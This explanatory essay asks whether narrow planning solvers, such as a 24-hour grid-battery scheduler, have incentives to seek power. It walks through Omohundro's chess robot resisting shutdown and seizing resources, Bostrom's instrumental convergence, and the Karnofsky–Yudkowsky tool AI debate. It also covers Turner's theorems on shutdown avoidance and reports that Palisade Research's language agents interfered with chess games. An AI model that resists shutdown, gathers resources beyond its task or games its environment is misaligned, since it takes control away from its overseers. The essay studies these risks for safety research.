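# Do narrow solvers that return a single plan have incentives to seek power?

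## What is a narrow solver, and what is claimed about it?

A narrow solver is a program that takes a problem from one domain and returns a plan that scores well on a stated objective. Airlines use such programs to assign crews to flights, and delivery firms use them to order the stops on a route. Much of the mathematics behind them dates from the mid-twentieth century, and many of their users would not call them artificial intelligence.

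Narrow solvers matter to AI safety because of a general argument about capable optimizers. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well towards almost any goal may have a reason to acquire them and to stop people from switching it off. Researchers call this power-seeking, which means choosing an action because it leaves the chooser able to achieve more later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length in support of the worry, complained in a 2025 essay that its central idea is "too often left amorphous", including in his own earlier work.

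One reply to the general argument is that it does not apply to narrow solvers. On this view, a program that returns one plan, drawn from a fixed list of moves in a single domain, cannot gather resources beyond its task and would gain nothing from them, however good it is at the task. The engineer K. Eric Drexler defended a broad version of this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which includes a chapter titled "Strong optimization can strongly constrain AI capabilities, behavior, and effects".

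### The battery example

Suppose a firm owns a grid battery and needs a schedule for tomorrow. The battery holds one megawatt-hour (MWh), fills or empties in one hour, starts the day empty and loses no energy. For each of the 24 hours, a solver chooses whether to charge, hold or discharge. Charging buys one MWh at that hour's price, and discharging sells one. The firm supplies a price forecast, and the solver returns the schedule with the highest profit at the forecast prices.

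The *plan* is the solver's whole output for one problem. Here it covers 24 hours, but the solver chooses all 24 moves together. The *closed action set* is the fixed list of moves that a plan may contain. With three moves available each hour, the solver can only return one of 3²⁴ sequences, about 282 billion.

The *domain model* is the set of equations, or the simulator, in which the solver predicts what a plan will do. For the battery, two equations are enough. Let xₜ be the move in hour t, with 1 for discharge, 0 for hold and −1 for charge, and let pₜ be the forecast price. Then:

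- stored energy after hour t = stored energy after the hour before − xₜ, and this amount must stay between 0 and 1;
- profit = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₂₄x₂₄.

That profit is the *score*, the number the solver maximizes. The solver computes it in the domain model from forecast prices, so it may differ from the money the firm makes tomorrow. A gap in the model can also produce a plan that no battery could carry out. For example, the model in *Optimized Operation of Standalone Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2025) includes a variable that stops the battery from charging and discharging at the same moment. Without it, the optimizer would schedule both at once whenever prices fell below zero, because the energy lost in the process would count as consumption the firm is paid for.

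The *horizon* is how far ahead consequences count towards the score, here 24 hours. If all prices are positive, the best plan leaves the battery empty at midnight, because leftover energy adds nothing to the score. The firm might prefer a charged battery for the next morning, but the solver will still sell all the energy unless someone writes that preference into the score.

*Correction* means any human act that stops, overrides or changes the solver or its plan. For example, a trader corrects the plan by swapping two hours of the schedule, and an engineer corrects the solver by stopping the program before it finishes. Resisting correction counts as power-seeking, as gathering resources does, because a system that cannot act has no power. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) states that, under nearly every definition of power-seeking, a power-seeking AI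 will avoid shutdown.

The example is simple but close to practice. *The Polyhedral Structure of Energy Storage Operations* (2025) reports tests on 1,000 battery problems of 24 steps each, which combine ten days of Danish day-ahead prices with 100 battery configurations. Unlike the two equations above, the model in *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty, Battery Design* (2026) includes charging losses, limits on the grid connection and separate prices for buying and selling, but its decision variables still describe only the battery and its exchanges with the grid.

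### How an exact solver searches

An exact solver returns a plan together with a guarantee that no other plan scores higher in the domain model. It could do this by scoring all 282 billion sequences, but most exact solvers use some form of branch and bound, which Ailsa Land and Alison Doig proposed in 1960. The solver splits the plans into groups by fixing the first few moves (branching). For each group, it calculates a ceiling, a profit that no plan in the group can exceed (bounding). It then discards every group whose ceiling is no higher than the profit of the best complete plan found so far.

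A day of only three hours, with invented prices of £50, £20 and £70 per MWh, has 27 possible sequences. A simple ceiling is the money made so far plus the income from selling one MWh in every remaining hour, whether or not the battery has anything to sell. No real schedule can earn more than this, though the ceiling is often far too high.

| Moves fixed so far | Money so far | Ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
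| Discharge | – | – | Impossible, as the battery is empty: 9 sequences discarded |
| Hold | £0 | £90 | Split further |
| Hold, charge | −£20 | £50 | Discharging in hour 3 completes a plan worth £50 |
| Hold, hold | £0 | £70 | Ceiling beats £50, so split further; best complete plan is worth £0 |
| Hold, discharge | – | – | Impossible: 3 sequences discarded |
| Charge | −£50 | £40 | Ceiling is below £50: 9 sequences discarded |

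The solver's answer is to hold, charge, then discharge, for a profit of £50. It calculated the profit of only four complete plans. It never found the best plan that starts with charging (buy at £50, hold, sell at £70, profit £20) because the £40 ceiling had already ruled it out.

Commercial solvers use tighter ceilings and handle far larger problems. *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (2026) describes a day of 96 steps, each with its own yes-or-no variable, as modest work for modern software. These solvers still work by comparing hypothetical schedules in memory, and no electricity moves until a person or another program uses the finished plan.

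### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the reply on behalf of narrow solvers runs as follows.

1. The solver's only output is one plan for each problem.
2. Every plan consists of moves from a closed action set, and no move in that set gathers resources outside the domain or interferes with correction.
3. The solver ranks plans only by their score, which it computes in the domain model over a fixed horizon.
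4. Nothing in the domain model stands for the solver's own computing power, its continued operation or the people who might correct it, so no plan scores higher by affecting them.
5. The program contains no other process that selects outputs by a different standard.

The conclusion is that the solver cannot gather outside resources or resist correction, would not score higher if it did, and has no tendency to do either.

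The word "outside" limits the claim to resources and people that do not appear in the domain model. In the three-hour example, the best plan spends £20 in the second hour to hold energy that it can sell for £70 in the third. This acquires a resource within the model for later use, so it fits the definition of power-seeking given above. Defenders of the reply can accept this, since the firm bought the solver for exactly that purpose.

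The premises also place no limit on how good the solver is. A slow solver and a perfect one choose from the same 282 billion sequences using the same sum. If the argument works, it keeps working as solvers improve, unlike a safety case that relies on a system being too weak to do harm.

### Ability, incentive and disposition

The conclusion contains three claims that people often run together. They need different evidence, and each could be true while the others are false.

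Ability concerns what the solver's output can bring about. The battery solver outputs 24 moves, none of which is to rent more servers. But ability also depends on how the output is used. In the day-ahead strategy of *Optimized Operation of Standalone Battery Energy Storage Systems*, the hourly charge and discharge values translate directly into energy trades, so the plan moves real money. Anyone who claims that a solver cannot do something therefore has to examine both the program and whatever uses its output.

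The question of incentive is whether gathering resources or resisting correction would raise the solver's score. For Carlsmith, a system has an overall incentive to seek power only if the best available plan that involves seizing it beats the best ordinary plan, after allowing for the chance of failure and for what the system would have to do along the way. He gives the example of an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has about an even chance of success, which would bring her $10 million and a life in hiding. Whether she has an overall incentive to do it depends partly on how much she likes her present job. Carlsmith also notes that a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit in principle from stolen computing power but have no time to steal it.

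Disposition is what the program actually tends to do, whether or not doing it would bring a benefit. The employee might profit from the theft and never consider it. A program might also seek power that would not benefit it. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes an agent called BoMAI, which works inside a sealed room and whose rewards are all final by the time the door opens, so power in the outside world is useless to it. But the paper adds that the agent must also *believe* this, because if its model of the world wrongly predicted a benefit from outside interference, it could attempt the interference anyway.

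A system's lack of ability is poor evidence about how it works internally. In his earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith defines an agentic planner as, roughly, a system that chooses among plans by using a model of the world. The definition doesn't require any particular set of opportunities for action. A system that can only answer questions may qualify, and the game-playing program MuZero does. On that definition, a program with a short list of possible outputs can still be an agent, although the list restricts what it can do.

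Engineers act on a solver's ability, incentives and disposition separately. Cutting its network connection reduces its ability without changing its score. Shortening its horizon can remove an incentive without cutting any connections. Neither step tests the solver's disposition, because that requires knowing how the program selects its outputs or watching what it does across many cases.

### How an agent differs

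Safety researchers worry most about systems that observe their surroundings, act, observe the result and choose again, often over a long period. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes one current type, the language agent. A user states an objective in ordinary words, a large language model develops a plan, and software carries out the plan, revising it as feedback arrives.

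Such an agent might run the battery for ten years, scored on total profit and allowed to send messages, sign contracts and spend the proceeds. A second battery bought in the first year would earn money in each of the following nine, while a shutdown in the second year would cost the agent most of the decade's profit. Both events would affect its score, and it has actions that could influence both. The formal theorems on power-seeking mostly concern decision-makers that move from state to state in this way, and that can benefit from keeping options open because they have more choices to make.

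The solver and this agent differ in how often they choose, how far ahead they consider consequences, what actions they can take and what their models include. The solver's safety could depend on any one of these differences or on a combination. Some systems fall between the two. *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* compares three ways to run a battery. The first is a schedule computed with perfect knowledge of future demand and solar output, which serves as a benchmark because no real operator has such knowledge. The second, model predictive control, computes a plan, carries out the first part, then takes new measurements and computes a new plan. The third, reinforcement learning, trains a controller by trial and error. All three take the same kinds of action with the same kind of equipment, but only the first uses a plan that is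 computed once and not revised.

### Why the question matters

Some safety proposals depend on optimizing hard within limits that people can check. The clearest example is a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed training special-purpose systems that combine high performance with safety guarantees specific to one domain and one finite period. It listed electricity dispatch with storage as one application. The proposal belongs to a wider family that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines by three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification according to that model.

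Performance is central to these plans. ARIA (2024) put the cost of balancing Britain's power grid at £7 billion for 2022/3 and argued that even small improvements in the energy sector could save huge sums. A grid operator therefore wants the best schedule available, since a merely acceptable one would cost more. If the argument for narrow solvers is sound, designers can push for the best schedule without creating a planner that has an incentive to escape its limits. If not, verification becomes much harder, because the solver may score higher by producing plans that get around the verifier.

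The programme has since changed direction. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (version 2.0, May 2026), reports that AI has progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on the original workflow now looks less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training models towards tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The new thesis still includes planning tools whose recommendations carry guarantees that others can check against a formal model, and it still lists energy dispatch. It gives branch and bound as one source of such guarantees. It also covers automated controllers that act on a system continuously, so the programme now funds work on both solvers and agents.

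Recent writers are cautiously hopeful about restricted systems. Carlsmith thinks people can probably get a lot of useful intellectual work from AI systems that lack the features needed for dangerous power-seeking, including systems that focus only on short periods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows that short-horizon AI could in principle avoid the goals of resource acquisition and self-preservation, "at least to some degree". It also expects developers to remain under economic pressure to build autonomous agents, whatever the merits of the alternatives.

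## Why might even a chess program be expected to seek resources?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. If this is true of every capable chess program, a narrow task offers no protection, and the argument for the battery solver fails too.

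### Omohundro's chess robot

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) sets out the reasoning in more detail. The chess robot has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, which rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a future in which someone unplugs it gets a low number. A robot that picks the actions with the highest expected utility will therefore act to prevent the unplugging. If it predicts that the roboticist will keep trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, since the utility function doesn't penalize murder.

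The argument depends heavily on the words "as many games as possible". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot plays one game a day, wins nine in ten and expects to run for 1,000 days. Its expected total is 900 wins. If its owner plans to unplug it after 100 days, that total falls to 90, so the robot could spend hundreds of days preventing the shutdown and still win more games. If the score covered only the game in progress, a shutdown would affect it only by coming before the end of that game.

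Omohundro made a similar case for resources. The robot needs computing power to run its search, and money would buy chess books and tuition, so he expected it to break into computers and rob banks. He also expected it to resist an engineer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because that would mean less chess. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly counteracts them.

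Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the argument to the claim that if a system's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play while switched off, it should try to stay on. The logic is simple, but it is harder to say which programs have a goal of that kind.

Omohundro (2009) partly answered this question in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his conference presentation. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions in the world most likely to accomplish its goal. It didn't matter to him whether the system used neural networks or theorem provers, but he assumed that it could model the future effects of its actions, and that its possible actions included changing its own software and hardware.

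He also considered whether designers could block some of those actions, for example by putting operating-system barriers around the program's code. He thought this was nearly hopeless, because an intelligent system would treat the barrier as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do the forbidden work.

This is a good reply when the system's model includes the barrier. The robot's model has to represent that the robot runs on a machine and that the barrier keeps it from performing better, and the robot needs another action that gets around the barrier. The battery solver's two equations represent neither a machine nor a barrier, and its search never generates an option that a barrier would have to stop.

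### Bostrom's general version

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized the argument into what he called the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list covers self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, noting that people have good reasons to file their tax returns but no drive to do so.

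Following an analysis by Dmitri Gallow, *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* separates the thesis into two claims, that power is useful across the relevant range of goals and that superintelligent agents will in fact pursue it. Power can be useful for a system's goal even if the system doesn't pursue it. For example, a chess engine plays better on faster hardware, so computing power is useful for winning, but a program that only picks among legal moves does nothing to obtain any.

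Bostrom also limited his argument for self-preservation to agents whose goals extend some way into the future and who could help achieve them by still being around. He noted that, in standard formal models, information has no value if it will never affect a decision. He added that agents without an easy way to acquire resources, or to turn them into something useful, may often find that doing so is not worth the effort.

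Two of his examples nevertheless show why a narrow goal may not stop a program from seeking resources. An agent that cared only about what happens in one small region of space would still have a reason to gather resources from outside, because it could use them to build computers to plan the region better and defences to protect it. An agent that wanted to make only 32 paperclips could, after making them, use extra resources to keep rechecking the count, as long as checking had no downside for it.

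So neither a narrow subject nor a modest target is enough to remove the incentive. If the battery solver is safe, it is more likely because its model contains no computers that might improve the schedule, and because further checking cannot raise the score once the search has proved that a schedule is the best one.

The table compares what the two arguments assume with what is true of the battery solver.

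| | Omohundro's chess robot | Bostrom's agent | Battery solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Winning as many games as possible | Almost any final goal that extends into the future | Profit from one 24-hour schedule at forecast prices |
| What its model must include | Itself, the people who might unplug it, and what money and computers can do | Its own effect on later events, and the uses and costs of resources | Stored energy and prices |
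| What it can do | Act in the world, including on its own code and hardware | Use any means it can discover | Charge, hold or discharge |
| How capable it is | "Sufficiently powerful" | Mainly a hypothetical superintelligence | Any level |

Later researchers turned versions of Bostrom's thesis into theorems with explicit assumptions. Even the informal arguments assume an agent with a goal that later events can help or harm, a model that connects those events to power, and some action that would obtain power.

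*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University site, goes further and calls the chess story incoherent. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so a strategy outside that space is impossible by definition, however much computing power the program has. This is a fair description of a conventional engine, but it doesn't refute Omohundro, because his robot searches over actions in the world, and a definition cannot guarantee that future chess programs will search a smaller space. The post itself later raises the case of algorithms with an extended search space.

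### The tool AI exchange

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He declined to recommend the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, partly because he thought it had neglected a difference between tools and agents.

His main example was Google Maps. As he understood it, the program considers several routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The user can then follow the route, change the settings or ignore the result. Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference between two sets of instructions:

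- A tool calculates which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data, and then summarizes the calculation for the user.
- An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action.

Karnofsky counted the chess engine Rybka as a tool. He thought it was a category error to say that such a program "wants" something, because its instructions don't tell it to maximize anything in the world. In his view, it therefore has no reason to mislead the user about its results. If more data would improve the answer, a tool can recommend collecting it, and people can decide whether to. Karnofsky also complained that Omohundro's paper assumed the point in dispute by defining artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and pursues them by acting in the world.

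Karnofsky was defending a much more ambitious tool than a battery solver. He hoped it would have general intelligence and could consider plans of any kind, as long as it only described them. If a user asked it how to win more chess games, it might rank bank robbery first and leave the user to reject the idea. A narrow solver cannot recommend a robbery, because its plans contain only moves from the list. But a solver isn't necessarily a tool in Karnofsky's sense. If software sends the battery schedule straight to the market without review, the firm is running what he would call an agent.

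Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had already argued against the idea of an AI that only answers questions. In an essay that Karnofsky quotes, he wrote that such a system still needs goals to decide how to think, including which knowledge to acquire and how to choose an answer from an enormous number of possible responses. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it failed to explain why existing software could optimize well while running as a tool.

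Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky focused on how the tool reports its results. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations, which no person could check. If a designer asked for plans that people can understand, the program would have to model its users and choose explanations by their predicted effect on those users. If its score depended on whether users reached a good outcome, a false explanation might score higher than a true one. If the score depended on how accurate users' beliefs were, the program might favour predictable outcomes over ones that were good for them.

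He also doubted that a general planner could work internally like Google Maps. Proving that any Rubik's Cube position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer took decades of mathematics and programming. A planner that could outdo people on such problems would have to do original research and write new programs, which is very different from scoring a list of routes. He noted that much existing software acts without asking for approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

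Yudkowsky objected that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, and that the danger depends on the mathematics a programmer would write to implement it. He did not claim that any particular failure was certain, or that a planner which only advises must be as dangerous as an agent. His objection is a serious problem for Karnofsky's general tool, but less of one for the battery solver, whose mathematics is already specified. The solver prints 24 moves and does not choose an explanation to go with them. The firm can recalculate the forecast profit with one sum, but it would need the solver's proof, or a second solver, to confirm that no schedule does better.

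### Drexler on time and resources

Karnofsky relied on what happens after the search, while Drexler, in his 2019 report, considered how pressure to perform well affects the system that carries out the search. Developers want results in limited time and at limited cost, so they favour systems that use little model capacity, training time or computation on anything outside the task. This preference grows stronger as they optimize harder. Drexler wrote that the components of a well-optimized system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination", and he concluded that, for a bounded task, stronger optimization constrains behaviour more tightly.

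He added that a system can't use facts absent from both its training and its inputs unless it can infer them, and that inference has limits. Someone who knew physics but no language, for example, couldn't reconstruct a Wikipedia article. Drexler likewise expected systems to reliably lack abilities far from their tasks, so a system built for vision wouldn't be able to prove theorems.

Suppose the firm gives its battery solver one second to produce a schedule. If the program used part of that second to predict what the firm's engineers would do, it would have less time to compare schedules. An engineer choosing between two versions of the solver would reject the slower one, even without knowing why it was slower.

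Drexler concluded that a system might perform unknown tasks, but not tasks that both used substantial resources and were irrelevant to the objectives people had set. This leaves room for irrelevant tasks that use few resources, and for resource-intensive tasks that improve the result. Omohundro's robot is an example of the second kind, because it acquires computers to help it win. If a solver could finish sooner by taking over another machine, and its developers measured only the finishing time, pressure for speed would favour the takeover. Drexler's argument therefore depends on the developers counting the resources that the system uses, and on the system being unable to improve its result by exceeding its limits.

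In a chapter of his report, Drexler also argued that Bostrom's two main theses, instrumental convergence and orthogonality, are in tension. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If so, Drexler argued, highly intelligent systems can have goals that give them no reason to seek power. This shows that such systems are possible, but not that developers will build them.

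Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, restated the case in terms of selection. Evolution kept organisms that survived and reproduced, so self-preservation shapes everything animals do. Machine learning keeps parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, and a system's own survival is not among those tasks. Drexler added in a footnote that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or to play at all. This bears on Omohundro's story, in which the robot's utility function rewarded the number of games it won and so gave it an interest in future games. Drexler also stressed that Bostrom's thesis applies to systems that act on final goals, not to those that merely reason about goals.

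Drexler makes an exception that matters for chess. Language models learn from text written by people who value their own survival and pursue power, and he accepts that a model can reproduce those patterns when the context calls for them. He names other routes to self-preserving behaviour, including reinforcement learning in an interactive environment and economic pressure. He thinks all of these result from particular design choices, which developers can change. Others doubt that developers can choose so freely. As its title suggests, *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* links competence at long tasks to behaviour that looks like wanting things. The battery solver's 24-hour plan gives little evidence for either view, since the solver never has to deal with surprises during those 24 hours.

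### Two ways of playing chess

A conventional chess engine works much like the battery solver. It takes a position, generates the legal moves, explores the replies to each, scores the resulting positions, and returns one move. The engine has no representation of the computer it runs on. However strong it is, White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and none of them affects that computer's settings.

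In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, asked language-model agents to play chess and gave them general access to a computer. The agents sometimes interfered with the game instead of playing it. The rules of chess were information about the task but did not limit what the agents could do. Because they could issue computer commands, they had many more options than the 20 legal first moves in chess.

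The agents' behaviour confirms part of what Omohundro expected, which is that a system with a harmless goal and a wide choice of actions may take a route its designers did not intend. But cheating at a game is not yet power-seeking in the sense used here, because an agent can win by interfering with the current game without becoming able to achieve more afterwards. Evidence for Omohundro's larger claim would be an agent that gathered computing power for later games, or prevented someone from switching it off so that it could keep playing.

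The action set may not explain the whole difference, because the engine and the agents also differ in other ways. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about computers and about people who cheat, while the engine's data concern chess positions. Developers also train language models to complete many kinds of task, and a model has to interpret a written instruction to win, whereas the engine has a fixed scoring rule. Playing strength may matter too, since a player who is likely to lose has more to gain from interfering.

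Separating these influences would require changing one thing at a time:

| | Output limited to legal moves | General access to a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional engine | Plays chess | Should still play chess, since its search generates only legal moves |
| Language model | Can affect the game only by playing, but may still represent other ways to win | Sometimes interferes with the game |

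The comparison between engines and Palisade's agents covers only the top-left and bottom-right cells. A direct test of the action set's effect would compare the two bottom cells, with the same model, instructions and opponent in each. Even that test would show only what the model was able to do, not its disposition.

The top row suggests another difference between conventional engines and language models. A conventional engine's search generates only chess moves as candidates, so giving it access to a computer doesn't add to the moves it considers. A language model can write almost anything, so separate software has to reject any output that isn't a legal move. Anyone who relies on that limit has to trust the filter as well as the model.

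## What do the theorems on power-seeking assume?

Bostrom's argument leaves important questions to judgement, such as how many goals make power useful and how to compare two amounts of power. Researchers have since replaced those judgements with definitions and proved theorems from them. A theorem covers only the cases that meet its assumptions, so we can find out whether it covers the battery solver by checking the solver against each assumption.

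In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved that in many simple environments, the best way to pursue most goals is to keep options open and avoid shutdown. They also noted that real tasks often hide information from the agent, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that the theorems do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Markov decision processes

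The theorems describe an agent in a Markov decision process, which is a standard model of step-by-step choice. It consists of:

- a finite list of states that the world can be in;
- a finite list of actions;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action;
- a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, which sets the weight of each later step relative to the one before.

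A reward function then gives every state a number. The agent follows a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, and collects the reward of each state it visits. Its total is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value at γ = 0.9 and about 0.1% at γ = 0.5. As γ falls to 0, the choice depends more and more on the reward of the next state alone. Turner and colleagues represent highly intelligent agents with optimal policies, which have the highest expected total discounted reward.

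The battery fits this model. Each state consists of the hour and whether the battery is full or empty, so there are about 50 states. (Profit depends on the move as well as the state, but a modeller can include the latest move in the state.) Two moves are possible in each state, because a full battery cannot charge and an empty one cannot discharge. So only 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) of the 282 billion sequences are feasible.

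The solver gives all 24 hours equal weight, so within the day it is as far-sighted as an agent with a discount factor of γ = 1. It is short-sighted only in that it gives no weight to anything after midnight. It chooses all its moves at once, but when prices are known in advance, an agent choosing hour by hour could not earn more.

### How the formula measures power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They write their measure in capitals, to keep it apart from the everyday word:

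POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s under a given reward function. The average is over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the total to an amount per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

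For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent in a terminal state can never leave it, so it receives the same reward at every step. That reward averages 0.5, so the agent's POWER is 0.5. An agent that can move to any of nine states and stay there will pick the one with the highest reward, which averages 0.9, so its POWER is 0.9.

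Which states have the most POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions. For example, shutdown has the most POWER if it is the only state with any reward. A route with more POWER also doesn't always lead to a higher total reward. In one of the paper's examples, a longer route leads to three permanent states and a shorter route leads to two of the same three. The longer route has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is better only when the state the shorter route misses has the highest reward, which happens one time in three.

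### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues count permutations when they claim that most reward functions favour an action. Each permutation assigns the values of one reward function to the states in a different order. An action tends to be optimal if, whatever those values are, at least as many permutations favour it as favour the alternative.

Suppose an agent stands at a junction. The left corridor leads to two rooms where it can stay forever, and the right corridor leads to three. Each corridor and room has a reward. If an assignment of rewards makes left better, we can swap the rewards of the two corridors, then swap the rewards of the two left rooms with those of two right rooms. The right side now offers everything that the left side did, plus one more room, so right is better. Each assignment that favours left can be paired in this way with its own assignment that favours right,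 so at least as many assignments favour right as favour left.

This is the reasoning behind Proposition 6.9, which applies at every discount rate if the options after one action contain a relabelled copy of the options after the other, and the agent can reach those options only by choosing between the two actions now. If, in addition, the agent cannot return to the junction after taking the action with fewer options, the other action also tends to lead to more POWER.

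The result is much weaker at γ = 0. Turner and colleagues note that if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, then left and right are equally likely to be optimal. The agent compares only the rewards in the two corridors and ignores later ones, so an extra room at the end of one corridor doesn't affect its choice.

### The result about shutdown

Proposition 6.9 requires a close match between two sets of options, which few environments provide. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a second result for agents that maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. Only the states or cycles where such an agent ends up affect this average. Theorem 6.13 shows that, under some conditions, if one set of these states or cycles contains a copy of another, the larger set tends to be optimal.

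It follows (Corollary 6.14) that an agent that could stay forever in any of several states tends not to end up in any particular one of them. For most states this is a modest claim. A robot that could idle anywhere in a room will tend not to settle at the exact centre, though it may well pass through. But if the model represents shutdown as a terminal state, an agent cannot pass through it on the way to somewhere else, so an agent that tends not to end there also tends never to enter it.

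A simple choice between two actions shows how much the discount rate matters. One action shuts the agent down permanently, and the other leads to a hub from which the agent can move to any of n permanent states. Every reward is again an independent random number between 0 and 1.

- At γ = 0, the agent compares the shutdown state with the hub. Each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so it picks shutdown with probability 1/2.
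- At γ = 1, it compares the shutdown state with the best of the n permanent states. Any of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so it picks shutdown with probability 1/(n + 1). For n = 9, this is 10%.

For discount rates in between, shutdown is optimal when its reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the hub's reward plus γ times the best permanent state's reward. With these rewards, the probability falls in a straight line from 1/2 to 1/(n + 1):

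| Permanent states beyond the hub | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 50% | 30% | 14% | 10% |
| 99 | 50% | 25.5% | 5.9% | 1% |

With nine permanent states, the hub has a POWER of 0.9 at every discount rate, compared with 0.5 for shutdown. The one-step chooser still gives up that power half the time, because it considers only the next reward and the benefit comes one step later.

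Setting γ to 0 removes the advantage of having more options later, but the agent can still have an immediate reason to avoid shutdown. The 50% figure comes from treating the two next states alike. If a designer gave the shutdown state a reward of 0 and every other state a reward of 1, an agent that considers only the next state would avoid shutdown every time.

### Pac-Man and the reserve of charge

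Turner and colleagues apply their corollary to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase a player through a maze. They keep the rules of movement but replace the usual score with every possible way of assigning rewards to the game's states. In their example, a ghost is close by on the left. If the player goes left, the game ends and stays in its final position forever. If the player goes right, thousands of other endings remain possible. Most of these reward functions therefore favour going right, even though most are nothing like the real score.

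A Pac-Man player can only steer up, down, left or right, so a tiny action set does not prevent power-seeking in the formal sense. That power-seeking is confined to the game, because the model has no state in which the player controls a second machine. Defenders of narrow solvers who cite a closed action set should therefore argue from what the actions can lead to. The number of actions proves little, since a single action such as "run this program" could have much wider effects than all of Pac-Man's moves.

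For the battery, the equivalent of staying alive is holding charge in reserve. Suppose two hours remain, and each price is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100 per MWh. The solver sees both prices before it chooses. With a full battery, it sells in the higher-priced hour and earns £66.67 on average. With an empty battery, it can profit only if the price rises, by buying in the first hour and selling in the second, and it earns £16.67 on average. A full battery is therefore worth £50 more, and the solver will turn down a sale now if a later one pays better.

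Counting permutations, by contrast, favors neither a full battery nor an empty one. A full battery can hold or discharge, and an empty one can hold or charge, so the same number of schedules follows from each. If someone swapped the labels "full" and "empty", the two sets of options would match exactly. Charge is valuable because people pay for electricity, but that is a fact about the particular score, which a count over all possible scores leaves out.

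### Choosers that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that these results often apply to less thorough optimizers too. The paper considers any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. A procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if every setting that makes it choose from the first set can be rearranged to make it choose from the second.

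In their simplified Pac-Man, the game can end with a ghost (death), a cherry or an apple, and the utilities are 10, 5 and 0. There are six possible settings, each assigning these utilities to the outcomes in a different way, and the ghost gets the 10 in two of them. Each of those two settings can be turned into two others where survival is best, by swapping the ghost's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's. Survival is therefore best in two-thirds of the settings. In general, if every setting that leads to death has n survival settings of its own, at least n/(n + 1) of all settings favour survival or are neutral. With n = 9 this bound is 90%, which matches the chance that a long-run chooser avoids shutdown in the fork with nine permanent states.

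The same fraction holds for several procedures that do not maximize anything:

- choosing the outcome with the *lowest* utility;
- choosing at random among outcomes that are good enough;
- drawing a few outcomes at random and taking the best of them;
- choosing at random, but with higher probabilities for better outcomes.

Weaker optimization is therefore not a general defence against power-seeking. The theorems don't apply to a procedure that always picks the ghost, because changing its utilities doesn't change its choice.

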